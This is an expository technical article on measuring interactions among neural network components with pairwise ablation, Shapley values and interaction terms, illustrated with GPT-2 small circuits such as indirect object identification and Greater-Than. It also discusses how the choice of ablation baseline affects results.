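# Shapley values and interaction indices for measuring non-additivity among network components

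## What it means for the effects of network components not to add up

To find out which parts of a trained neural network matter for a task, researchers disable one part, run the network again and measure how much its performance drops. When they disable two parts together, the drop often differs from the sum of the two separate drops. It can be larger if either part can do the job alone, or smaller if neither is useful without the other. In both cases, the effects of the two parts are non-additive, and researchers say that the parts interact.

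The simplest way to measure non-additivity is a pairwise ablation matrix, which lists, for every pair of parts, the difference between the effect of disabling both and the sum of their separate effects. A part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is its average contribution across many combinations of disabled and intact other parts. Interaction indices extend this idea to pairs and larger groups. All three methods work by disabling some parts and scoring the network that remains.

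### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer of the network usually has two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token separately and consists of neurons, each of which applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. After the last layer, the network turns the stream into logits, one raw number for every token that might come next. From here on, a component is any part a researcher can remove by intervening on the network: a neuron, a head, an MLP block or a whole layer.

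Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *Weight Patching* (2026) divides this sum more finely, treating each head and each MLP neuron as a unit that contributes one term. Removing a unit is then easy to define, because it means changing one term.

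The effects of components on the final answer need not add, even though their outputs do. Later components take the whole residual stream as input and apply non-linear functions to it, so changing one component's output can change what every later component does with the others. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the interaction between a component and the paths around it is zero when everything downstream is affine (a linear map plus a constant). Real transformers are not affine downstream, although they can come close over small changes.

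### Ablation and the score v(S)

Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value, such as zero or the component's average output, without changing any weights or retraining the network afterwards. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) explains that even brief retraining for every combination of removed parts would take far too much computation. A retrained network could also learn a new way to do the task, and the measurement would then describe a different network.

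N is the set of all components under study, and S is any subset of N. The score v(S) is the network's performance when only the components in S are intact and the rest are ablated. v(N) is therefore the score of the intact network, and v(∅) is the score with every component in N ablated. Performance can be accuracy, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, or any other numerical measure. Researchers normally average it over many inputs. Higher scores should mean better performance, so an error measure has to have its sign flipped.

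The single effect of a component is the drop in score when it alone is ablated, v(N) − v(N without it). If the single effect is negative, the network scores higher without the component, which happens more often than one might expect.

### The interaction term

Take two components i and j, and let T be the context, the set of other components left intact during the measurement. The interaction term is

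v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

One way to read this is as a change in what i is worth. When j is present, i adds v(T with i and j) − v(T with j). When j is missing, i adds v(T with i) − v(T). The interaction term is the first amount minus the second, and it comes out the same if i and j swap places. When the context contains every other component, the formula rearranges into something more familiar to anyone who runs ablations:

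interaction term = (single effect of i + single effect of j) − joint damage,

where joint damage is the drop in score with both ablated. A positive term means that the joint damage is less than the sum, and the pair is complementary. A negative term means that the joint damage exceeds the sum, and the pair is redundant. This is the sign convention throughout.

Four tiny networks with only two components, A and B, show the range of possibilities.

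| Case | Both intact | Only A | Only B | Neither | Single effect of A | Single effect of B | Joint damage | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Chain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

In the additive case, A contributes 2 and B contributes 1 regardless of the other's state, so these two numbers fully describe the pair's combined effect.

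In the chain, B can only work on what A produces. Ablating either one reduces the score from 1 to 0, so the single effects sum to 2, twice the total score. Treating single effects as shares of the total therefore overcounts the components' contributions.

The backup pair has the opposite problem. Each component can do the job alone, so both single effects are zero, as they would be for two components that do nothing (scores 1, 1, 1, 1). Only ablating both components together distinguishes the two cases. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, derivatives and single-ablation effects, so no score built from those quantities can tell them apart.

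In the exclusive-or case, either component alone gives a score of 1, but the two together give 0. Both single effects are negative because ablating either component raises the score, yet ablating both leaves it at 0. The sign convention labels this pair "redundant", and more strongly so than the backup pair, although that label leaves out the way the two components interfere with each other. Ghorbani and Zou describe the opposite case, two neurons that help only if both are present or both absent. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the interaction term is +2. Each neuron looks indispensable when ablated alone, but ablating both does not lower the score. "Complementary" and "redundant" are therefore best taken as names for the sign of the interaction term. They describe the chain and the backup well and other mechanisms less well.

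Papers differ in both the sign and the names they use. Many report joint damage minus the sum of the single effects, which gives the same number as the measure used here but with the opposite sign. Gong and colleagues do this, so the backup pair in the table would score +1 under their convention. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. Their INT, for a component and the paths around it, has the sign used here, while their xINT, for two components patched together, has the opposite sign.

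The meaning of "redundant" also varies between papers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats joint damage far above the sum of the individual damages as a mark of redundancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of heads involved in sycophancy, calls a pair "synergistic" when joint damage is above the sum and "redundant" when it is below. Readers comparing results across papers should recompute the interaction from the four scores.

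### Why anyone measures it

If two components contribute independently, their effects add up. If their interaction term is clearly different from zero, the effect of each depends on the other. This can happen because one component uses the other's output, because both feed the same later computation, or because the score is a nonlinear function of the network's output. The interaction term alone can't distinguish between these causes. An average of zero doesn't prove independence either, because positive terms on some inputs can cancel negative terms on others.

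Additivity also matters in practice, because researchers commonly rank components by their single effects and then remove, keep or edit whole sets of them. This works only if the single effects roughly add up. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) tests this in video transformers and finds that rankings of individual heads do not fully predict the loss from ablating sets of heads. Heads that attend to nearby parts of the picture could matter more as a group than their individual ranks indicate.

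### From coalition games to lesioned networks

According to *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008), Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953, and it became a central concept of cooperative game theory. The original problem was to assign a worth to each of several players who earn something together, when different subsets of them would earn different amounts. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley describes the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". If we replace players with components and earnings with v(S), the value is a component's average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the components.

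Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from what goes wrong when it is damaged, but single lesions can mislead. In the Sprague effect, an animal that has lost part of its vision after a lesion to the visual cortex recovers some of it after a second lesion, to the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. The first lesion alone would suggest that the cortex is necessary for the lost vision. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) concluded that single lesions are inadequate for deciphering even simple neuronal systems. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which uses the Shapley value to measure both the individual contributions of elements and the interactions between them.

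This method is harder to apply to human brains than to artificial networks, because researchers can run an artificial network with any combination of components damaged but can't choose a patient's lesions. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, applied it to 148 stroke patients, dividing each hemisphere into eight regions. That gives 256 possible combinations of damaged and intact regions per hemisphere, but the patients had only 77 lesion patterns in the left hemisphere and 72 in the right, so the researchers used a statistical model to predict scores for all 256.

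In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a small network that played Space Invaders. They lesioned every neuron and every connection one at a time, then sampled a thousand orderings to estimate Shapley values. Silencing neuron 0 did almost nothing, but cutting one of its eleven connections, a loop back to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network. Silencing the whole neuron therefore did less damage than cutting one of its connections, which is impossible if effects add and each connection either helps or does nothing. Shapley values ranked neuron 0 first. The network was small and played only modestly well, which makes the result more worrying for anyone relying on single ablations in a large network.

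Ghorbani and Zou had by then scaled the approach up to deep image classifiers. They estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of a network called Inception-v3 (a filter is the counterpart of a neuron in an image network). Earlier work had computed Shapley values for neurons only in fairly small models, for pruning. In 2026 several groups studied interactions among the attention heads of transformers, repeatedly using the same small task.

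### The standard test case: indirect object identification

The task is to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object. The model is GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", called the logit difference. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

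They then worked backwards from the output to find the heads responsible. In their account, 26 heads in seven classes work together to find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
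| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has already occurred |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, attending to the token that the previous-token heads marked |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
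| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend in the same way but push the output against the name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | A mixed group whose direct effect on the answer stands out once the name movers are gone |

This circuit is useful for studying interactions because Wang and colleagues ablated whole groups of heads as well as single ones. They expected the task to fail when they ablated all three name movers, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, which led them to the backups. Gong and colleagues repeated the test on their own prompts, where the intact model's logit difference was 2.57. Ablating the name movers lowered it by 0.28. Ablating the name movers and all eight backups together lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual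 effects, so the group as a whole is redundant.

The circuit also contains chains, in which the S-inhibition heads depend on a signal from the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 36 pairs that link them. With the sign used here, every interaction term is positive, ranging from 0.004 to 0.503. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026), which splits each pair's interaction into separate redundancy and synergy parts, also finds the strongest synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads.

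Other pairs are harder to classify. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 when S-inhibition head 8.6 is ablated, which gives an interaction term of about −0.6. Backup pairs also have a negative term, but neither of these heads takes over for the other. The term is negative here because 10.7 lowers the logit difference more when 8.6 is present.

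Vaidyanathan and colleagues fairly call IOI the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, and the most common benchmark for methods that locate responsible components, but the known IOI circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect their 26-head circuit and the full model differently. They found sets for which the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original score.

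Even the backup label is uncertain for some heads. Head 10.2 acts like a backup, since its single effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers are ablated. But in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, which most closely resemble name movers, have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated. Part of the disagreement may come from the method, because Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with an average over many sentences, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced it with the output on one other sentence.

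## Choosing what replaces a removed component

Computing v(S) requires choosing what replaces the components outside S. This choice affects how large single effects look and can change whether a pair is complementary or redundant. It may also account for part of the disagreement over the IOI backup heads.

### Five replacement values

| Ablation | What it writes | What the drop in score reflects |
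|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Everything the component adds, including any constant part |
| Mean | The component's average output over a set of inputs | Only what varies from input to input |
| Resample | Its output on a random other input | Lost information about this input, plus false information about it |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched input that differs in one relevant respect | Dependence on that one respect |
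| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest average loss | The least damage possible without information from the component |

Zero ablation removes whatever a component does on every input, while mean ablation keeps it. If a head adds the same push toward names in every IOI sentence, that push is part of the head's average output, so mean ablation leaves it in place. The mean depends on which inputs are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the IOI template but three unrelated names, so their mean keeps what the template contributes and drops information about which name occurred twice.

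*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm caused by the inserted value, which can make later layers respond as if the input were a different one or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

A component might output +1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 when it is singular. Resample ablation will sometimes write +1 into a singular sentence, which contradicts the information in other components. Mean ablation writes a value near 0, which this component never produces. Later layers might treat that value as "unknown", but nothing in training guarantees that. Zeroing has the same problem, and it can also change the overall size of the residual stream, which later LayerNorm steps then rescale.

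Counterfactual ablation reduces the contradictions by taking the replacement from a sentence that shares nearly every word with the original, but the replacement may still carry useful information about the original input. Li and Janson call this partial ablation, as opposed to total ablation, where the replacement is independent of the input. Counterfactual ablation also requires matched sentences, which are easy to construct for IOI and much harder to construct for open-ended tasks.

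Optimal ablation is a total method that replaces a component's output with a constant. Li and Janson find the constant by starting from the mean and using gradient descent to bring the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's. No other total method can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average loss over a mixture can't be lower than the loss of its best member. Any extra damage under zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

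On IOI in GPT-2 small, the damage under optimal ablation for the median attention head or MLP block was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation, and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most components do little on this task, so the ratios may look better for the few that matter. Li and Janson also ranked the components by damage and compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resample, 0.825 for mean, and only 0.590 for zero.

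When two components are removed together, optimal ablation requires a choice between optimizing their replacement constants jointly and using the constants found for each component separately. Joint optimization gives a loss equal to or lower than the separate constants do. If the score is the negative of this loss, joint optimization therefore raises the interaction term or leaves it unchanged. Keeping each component's constant fixed across all four scores avoids this, but the pair of constants may then not be optimal.

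Zeroing can also break a model outright. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed groups of roughly five to ten heads in two reasoning models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced all four benchmark scores to 0, including the score on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the same kind of ablation raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 40.0 to 50.0. A score of 0 on a multiple-choice test suggests that the model stopped giving usable answers rather than that it reasoned poorly. After that, ablating another component does no further damage, so the joint damage is less than the sum of the individual damages and the two components look complementary.

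Replacing a component's output with zero doesn't always do more damage than replacing it with the mean, however. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed growing numbers of feature maps (the outputs of filters) from image classifiers, and zeros did significantly less damage than means. Their networks used ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input, so later layers had probably received many zeros during training. Attention heads have no such default output.

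It also matters where in the network the replacement goes. An attention block concatenates its heads' outputs and multiplies them by an output matrix, which mixes them. After that step, every slice of the block's output contains contributions from all the heads, so zeroing a slice does not remove a single head, even though it is a natural way to write "zero out head h" in code. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing an output slice with zeroing the head before the mixing step, on a controlled copying task. The two sets of head effects are essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their top-five lists have no head in common. A pairwise matrix built by zeroing output slices would therefore not measure interactions between heads.

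### How the replacement defines the interaction

Suppose the score is the product of two components' outputs, v = x·y, with x = 3 and y = 2 on the current input. Such products are common in transformers, since an attention head multiplies its attention weights by value vectors. The replacement values, or baselines, are x′ and y′.

| Baselines (x′, y′) | Both intact | Only x | Only y | Neither | Interaction term |
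|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (2, 1) | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (4, 1) | 6 | 3 | 8 | 4 | −1 |

The function and the input are the same in all three rows. Only the baselines change, and the pair goes from strongly complementary to weakly complementary to redundant. The general form shows why:

xy − xy′ − x′y + x′y′ = x(y − y′) − x′(y − y′) = (x − x′)(y − y′).

The interaction term is the product of the signed changes that ablation makes to the two components' values. It is positive when both baselines are below the original values or both are above them, and negative when one is below and the other above. If either baseline equals the original value, the term is zero because that ablation changes nothing. If the score were additive, such as x + y, the same four-score calculation would give zero for any choice of baselines. When the score is not additive, the size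 and sign of the interaction can depend on the baselines.

Some functions have a right baseline, though not necessarily all. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies baselines for the inputs of a network, such as masked pixels, and gives the example w(x − 2)(y − 3), with x = 3 and y = 4, where the right baselines are (2, 3). Setting either variable to its baseline makes the product zero, so the analysis assigns the whole output, w, to the pair and nothing to either variable alone. With baselines (1, 1), the pair gets 6w, x and y alone get −4w and −3w, and a constant 2w is left over. The paper proves that m wrong baselines can split a single joint effect into as many as 2^m separate ones.

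They propose learning the baselines that give the simplest explanation. They score each method by how much of the original joint effects remains after masking and how much new effect masking adds, so lower is better. On images of handwritten digits, zero baselines scored 1.17 and mean baselines 0.30. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, zero baselines did better, at 0.66 against 0.80 for the mean. Learned baselines did best on both, at 0.22 and 0.12. But a trained network doesn't come with a formula that shows where each factor vanishes, and choosing the baseline with the fewest interactions biases the result toward finding few, which is a drawback when the goal is to measure interactions.

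### Averaging over resampled inputs

With resample ablation, x′ and y′ are random, so researchers average each score over many draws. If the draws for the two components are independent, the interaction term for a product becomes (x − E[X])(y − E[Y]), where E[X] and E[Y] are the averages of x and y over the inputs. This matches the mean-ablation result for a pure product, but the two methods give different results for most other functions, because a function's average output differs from its output at the average values of x and y.

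MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, who did the work mostly while at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, use the same product to introduce a somewhat different measure, which they define for general functions in *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (2023). They start from the score on the current input and subtract three things: the average score over all inputs, the amount x matters when y is average, and the amount y matters when x is average. Whatever is left is the interaction. For the product,

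xy − E[XY] − (x − E[X])E[Y] − (y − E[Y])E[X] = (x − E[X])(y − E[Y]) − Cov(X, Y).

The covariance Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] measures how much X and Y rise and fall together across inputs. Subtracting it from (x − E[X])(y − E[Y]) gives the Wick product of x and y. The generalized Wick product decomposition (GWPD) extends this to arbitrary functions, splitting any score into an overall average, a part for each component and a part for each larger set of components. If the function is linear, the part for each pair is zero.

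A companion measure applies to the whole set of inputs instead of one. It is the average score when X and Y come from the same input, minus the average when they come from two unrelated inputs. When the score is the product of X and Y, this is exactly the covariance, so MacLeod and colleagues call the measure a generalized covariance. It belongs to the generalized cumulant product decomposition (GCPD), which splits the average score in a similar way. Averaging the four-score interaction term over all inputs, with independent resampling, gives the generalized covariance. The Wick product is the term on one input minus that average.

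For example, suppose X is 1 or 3 and Y is 0 or 2, with each variable taking each value half the time, so their averages are 2 and 1. When x = 3 and y = 2, the interaction term is (3 − 2)(2 − 1) = 1.

- If high X always comes with high Y, the only other input has x = 1 and y = 0, and its term is also 1. The average is 1, and the Wick product is 0 on both inputs.
- If X and Y vary independently, there are four equally common inputs, with terms of 1, −1, −1 and 1. The average is 0, and the Wick product at x = 3, y = 2 is 1.

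The pair interacts on this input in both cases, but it interacts more than usual only in the second. MacLeod and colleagues wanted to detect new interactions on inputs unlike those people have checked, and the excess over the average suits that purpose. For a pairwise ablation matrix, the plain four-score term is easier to interpret.

When a run ablates both components, their replacements can come from the same donor input or from two different donors. The formulas above are for two donors. With a single donor, the score with neither component intact averages to E[XY] instead of E[X]E[Y], which adds the covariance to the interaction term. In the case where X and Y rise together, the term at x = 3, y = 2 becomes 2 instead of 1. Both choices are defensible, since a single donor makes the two replacements consistent with each other, but a paper's interaction terms are ambiguous if it doesn't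 state which choice was used.

### Corrupting a component and restoring it

Counterfactual ablation is one half of activation patching, which uses a clean prompt and a corrupted version of it. In noising, researchers run the clean prompt and overwrite one component with its value from the corrupted run. In denoising, they run the corrupted prompt and restore the component's clean value. Both seem to measure what the component contributes.

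Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the two results differ by an interaction term. Treat the component as i, and treat everything that reaches later layers by routes around it as j. For an attention head, j is the residual stream from earlier layers plus the other heads in its layer. Noising measures what the component adds when j is clean, and denoising measures what it adds when j is corrupted. The difference between these two amounts is the interaction term from the previous section, so

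noising effect = denoising effect + interaction with the rest of the model.

This means that a single-component experiment already contains an interaction, whether or not the researcher wanted one. In GPT-2 small on IOI, with corrupted prompts in which no name occurs twice, the size of it is striking:

| Head | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
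|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 (name mover) | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1 | 12 |
| 5.5 (induction) | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 | 19 | 2 |

Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run (denoising) recovers much of the logit difference, but corrupting it in a clean run (noising) reduces the difference only slightly, because the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss. Head 5.5 shows the reverse. Restoring its clean output doesn't help when the rest of the model is processing three unrelated names, but corrupting it in a clean run removes information that later heads can use. Neither method measures a head's true importance, since noising ranks heads with backups too low and denoising misses heads that depend on others.

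The size of the interaction depends on how far the corruption moves things. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in everything that goes around it, and Ψ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the final score. Imagine moving the component a fraction s of the way from corrupted to clean, and the rest a fraction t of the way. The four runs are the corners of this square. The interaction is how much the effect of moving s from 0 to 1 changes as t also goes from 0 to 1, which equals the integral of the mixed second derivative of the score over the square. Written out, this gives

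interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ (its Hessian), averaged over the square. Second derivatives measure curvature, meaning how quickly slopes change. The formula leads to a bound:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (the largest curvature of Ψ on the square),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of a change and the curvature is the spectral norm of the Hessian. The product x·y is the simplest case. Its mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, so the formula gives back (x − x′)(y − y′), and the bound holds with equality.

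If the corruption barely changes either the component or the rest of the network, the interaction must be small unless the curvature is extreme. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked part of this on six IOI heads by moving each head's replacement gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance from the clean value.

They then ranked all the heads by noising and by denoising and correlated the two rankings:

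| Task | Model | What the corruption changes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word, between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Swaps the two names | 0.919 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Puts in new names, none repeated | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Puts in new names, none repeated | 0.15 |

A low correlation between rankings can exaggerate the disagreement, because most heads have effects near zero and tiny differences can reorder them. But important heads, such as 9.9 and 5.5, also change rank.

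High agreement alone is not a good enough reason to choose a corruption. When the corruption swaps the names, both prompts still contain a repeated name in the same place, so heads that detect repetition contribute little. None of the four induction heads, including 5.5, then ranks in the top 26 under noising. The interaction is smaller because the experiment no longer tests what those heads do.

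Artificial models can mislead in the same way. Tracr compiles small programs into transformer weights, and researchers use the resulting models to test circuit-finding methods because they know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 for any component on any input. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so an interaction can arise only when a later operation combines the component's output with something else the corruption changed, for example by comparing two counts. A method that ignores interactions could do very well on such programs and still fail on GPT-2.

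### What happens when researchers switch methods

Several recent papers repeat an analysis under another kind of ablation, and most report that their conclusions hold. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablates the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for grade-school maths problems. Accuracy falls by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, a gap well within the spread between random subsamples. The paper uses zero ablation everywhere else, so this check could not find heads that matter only under mean ablation. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) changes where heads attend instead of what they output. Across 180 small transformers, replacing each attention pattern with a uniform or average one gives the same result.

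Li and Subramani (2026) report the most thorough check in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They used two automated methods to extract circuits for six tasks in five models, then measured how much accuracy each task lost when they ablated its own circuit or another task's. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80, depending on the extraction method.

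These are all drops in score, but an interaction term is a difference between drops, which is more sensitive to the choice of replacement. One such difference is Li and Subramani's specificity gap, which is the damage from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average damage from ablating other tasks' circuits. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, they report ten gaps, one for each model and extraction method. Three of them change sign between zero and mean ablation, even though the underlying drops agree almost perfectly. All three are small, at most 3.5 points under either type of ablation. Small interaction terms could change sign in the same way.

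Direct evidence on interaction terms is scarcer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interactions for six pairs of early MLP blocks in GPT-2 small under both mean and resample ablation. All six terms kept their signs and their order by size, though individual terms differed by about 1% to nearly half between the two methods. This result is encouraging, but the test was mild because both replacements came from the same set of corrupted prompts.

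### A working procedure

1. Pick the replacement that fits the question. To find out whether two heads interact in tracking which name occurred twice, use counterfactual prompts that differ in exactly that. To predict what pruning both heads would do, use zeros. If the task has no natural matched prompts, use mean or resample ablation, or optimal ablation if the budget allows the search.
2. Keep the replacement rule the same in all four scores, and write down the details that change the result: which inputs went into the mean, whether joint replacements share a donor, and where in the block the overwriting happens.
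3. Repeat the measurement with at least one replacement of a different kind. Means over two similar sets of prompts are too alike to count.
4. Report the sign of each pair under every replacement, along with the rank correlation between the sizes. Call a pair complementary or redundant without qualification only if its sign survives and each term is clearly distinguishable from zero. If the sign flips, give both values and name the replacements. Averaging them would hide a real dependence, as it would for x·y with baselines on opposite sides of 3.

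## Measuring interactions by removing components in pairs

After choosing a replacement rule, a researcher can compute a pairwise ablation matrix with only forward passes and arithmetic. The researcher fixes a set of prompts and a score, runs the intact network on every prompt, then runs it again with each component ablated alone and with each pair ablated together. The entry for a pair is the sum of the drops in score from ablating each component alone, minus the drop from ablating both. The scale of the score matters because two components can have additive effects on a logit but non-additive effects on the probability computed from it.

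Nearly all of the computing goes into the pairs. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 26 of them in the IOI circuit:

| Ablated together | Runs for all 144 heads | Runs for the 26 circuit heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| One head | 144 | 26 |
| Two heads | 10,296 | 325 |
| Total for the matrix | 10,441 | 352 |
| Three heads (extra) | 487,344 | 2,600 |

Each run evaluates the whole prompt set, so with 1,000 prompts the full matrix needs about 10.4 million forward passes. This is practical for a small model and short prompts. Adding every triple would multiply the number of passes by almost 48.

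Shortlisting components greatly reduces the number of pairs to test, but choosing those with the largest single effects will leave out dormant backups. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 are both listed as IOI backups, yet Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured single effects of only about 0.05 for them. It is safer to pick components by what they attend to or where they sit in the network, or to sample pairs at random.

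### An entry from the Greater-Than circuit

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. The score is the average logit of the two-digit endings above 32 minus the average logit of the rest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the early MLP blocks on 1,000 such prompts. They replaced each block's output with its average over prompts whose first year ends in 01, where almost any ending is correct.

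Ablating MLP1 (the block in layer 1) lowers the score by 0.374, ablating MLP2 lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107. So

interaction term = 0.374 + 0.517 − 1.107 = −0.216,

and the pair is redundant. Put another way, MLP2 is worth 0.517 while MLP1 is intact and 0.733 once MLP1 is gone. The six pairs among the first four blocks give this matrix:

| | MLP1 | MLP2 | MLP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
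| MLP0 | +0.286 | +0.391 | +0.361 |
| MLP1 | | −0.216 | +0.039 |
| MLP2 | | | −0.134 |

Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who described this circuit in 2023, presented the early blocks as a chain in which each block relies on the ones before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. They did not ablate combinations of blocks. A pure chain would have no negative entries. MLP0's row has none, but the entries for MLP2 with MLP1 and with MLP3 are negative, which suggests that MLP2 partly does the same job as its neighbours. Each entry is the net effect of dependence and overlap, so the +0.039 for MLP1 with MLP3 could mean that MLP3 depends only weakly on MLP1, or that it depends strongly on MLP1 and also overlaps with it.

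The size of an interaction term can also rule out some explanations. Once j is ablated, i's effect equals its single effect minus the term. In a chain, ablating one component can reduce the other's effect to zero but not below, so the term can't exceed the smaller single effect. A larger term means that at least one component switches from helping to hurting when the other is ablated.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a clear case in a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. For two heads in its first layer, the single effects under zero ablation sum to 2.244, but the joint damage is only 0.732, so the interaction term is +1.512. At least one head must have a single effect of half the sum (1.122) or more, so ablating both heads does less damage than ablating that one alone. The paper calls the pair redundant and cites their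 high cosine similarity, but if each head could replace the other, the joint damage would be greater than the sum. It looks more as if the network performs tolerably with neither head and poorly with only one.

### Error bars

Scores vary widely from prompt to prompt, so every entry needs a confidence interval. The simplest method is to compute the interaction term separately for each prompt, using that prompt in all four scores, and report the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of prompts. For MLP1 and MLP2 this gives −0.216 ± 0.013. That interval implies a standard deviation across prompts of about 0.21, almost as large as the mean in magnitude. If the terms are roughly normally distributed, the pair is complementary on about 15% of prompts.

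Using the same prompts throughout usually makes the interval much narrower, because a hard prompt tends to lower all four scores and most of that shift cancels. Let a be the score with both components intact, b and c the scores with only one intact, and d the score with neither. Then

Var(a − b − c + d) = the four variances − 2[Cov(a,b) + Cov(a,c) + Cov(b,d) + Cov(c,d)] + 2[Cov(a,d) + Cov(b,c)].

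With separate prompts for each score, all the covariances are zero. Using the same prompts for all four scores lowers the variance of the term when the first bracket is larger than the second. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* proves the same condition for sharing replacement values across the four scores, a method it calls diamond sampling. If all four scores have equal variance and each pair has a correlation of 0.9, sharing prompts cuts the variance of the term by a factor of ten, so a tenth of the prompts would give the same precision.

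With very few prompts, even sharing may not make the estimates precise enough. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured pairs of neurons in two language models on 16 prompts and concluded that the interactions were noisy rather than coherent. With 16 prompts, the Greater-Than intervals would extend about 0.09 to 0.17 on each side of the estimate, so the entry of +0.039 for MLP1 and MLP3 would be indistinguishable from zero.

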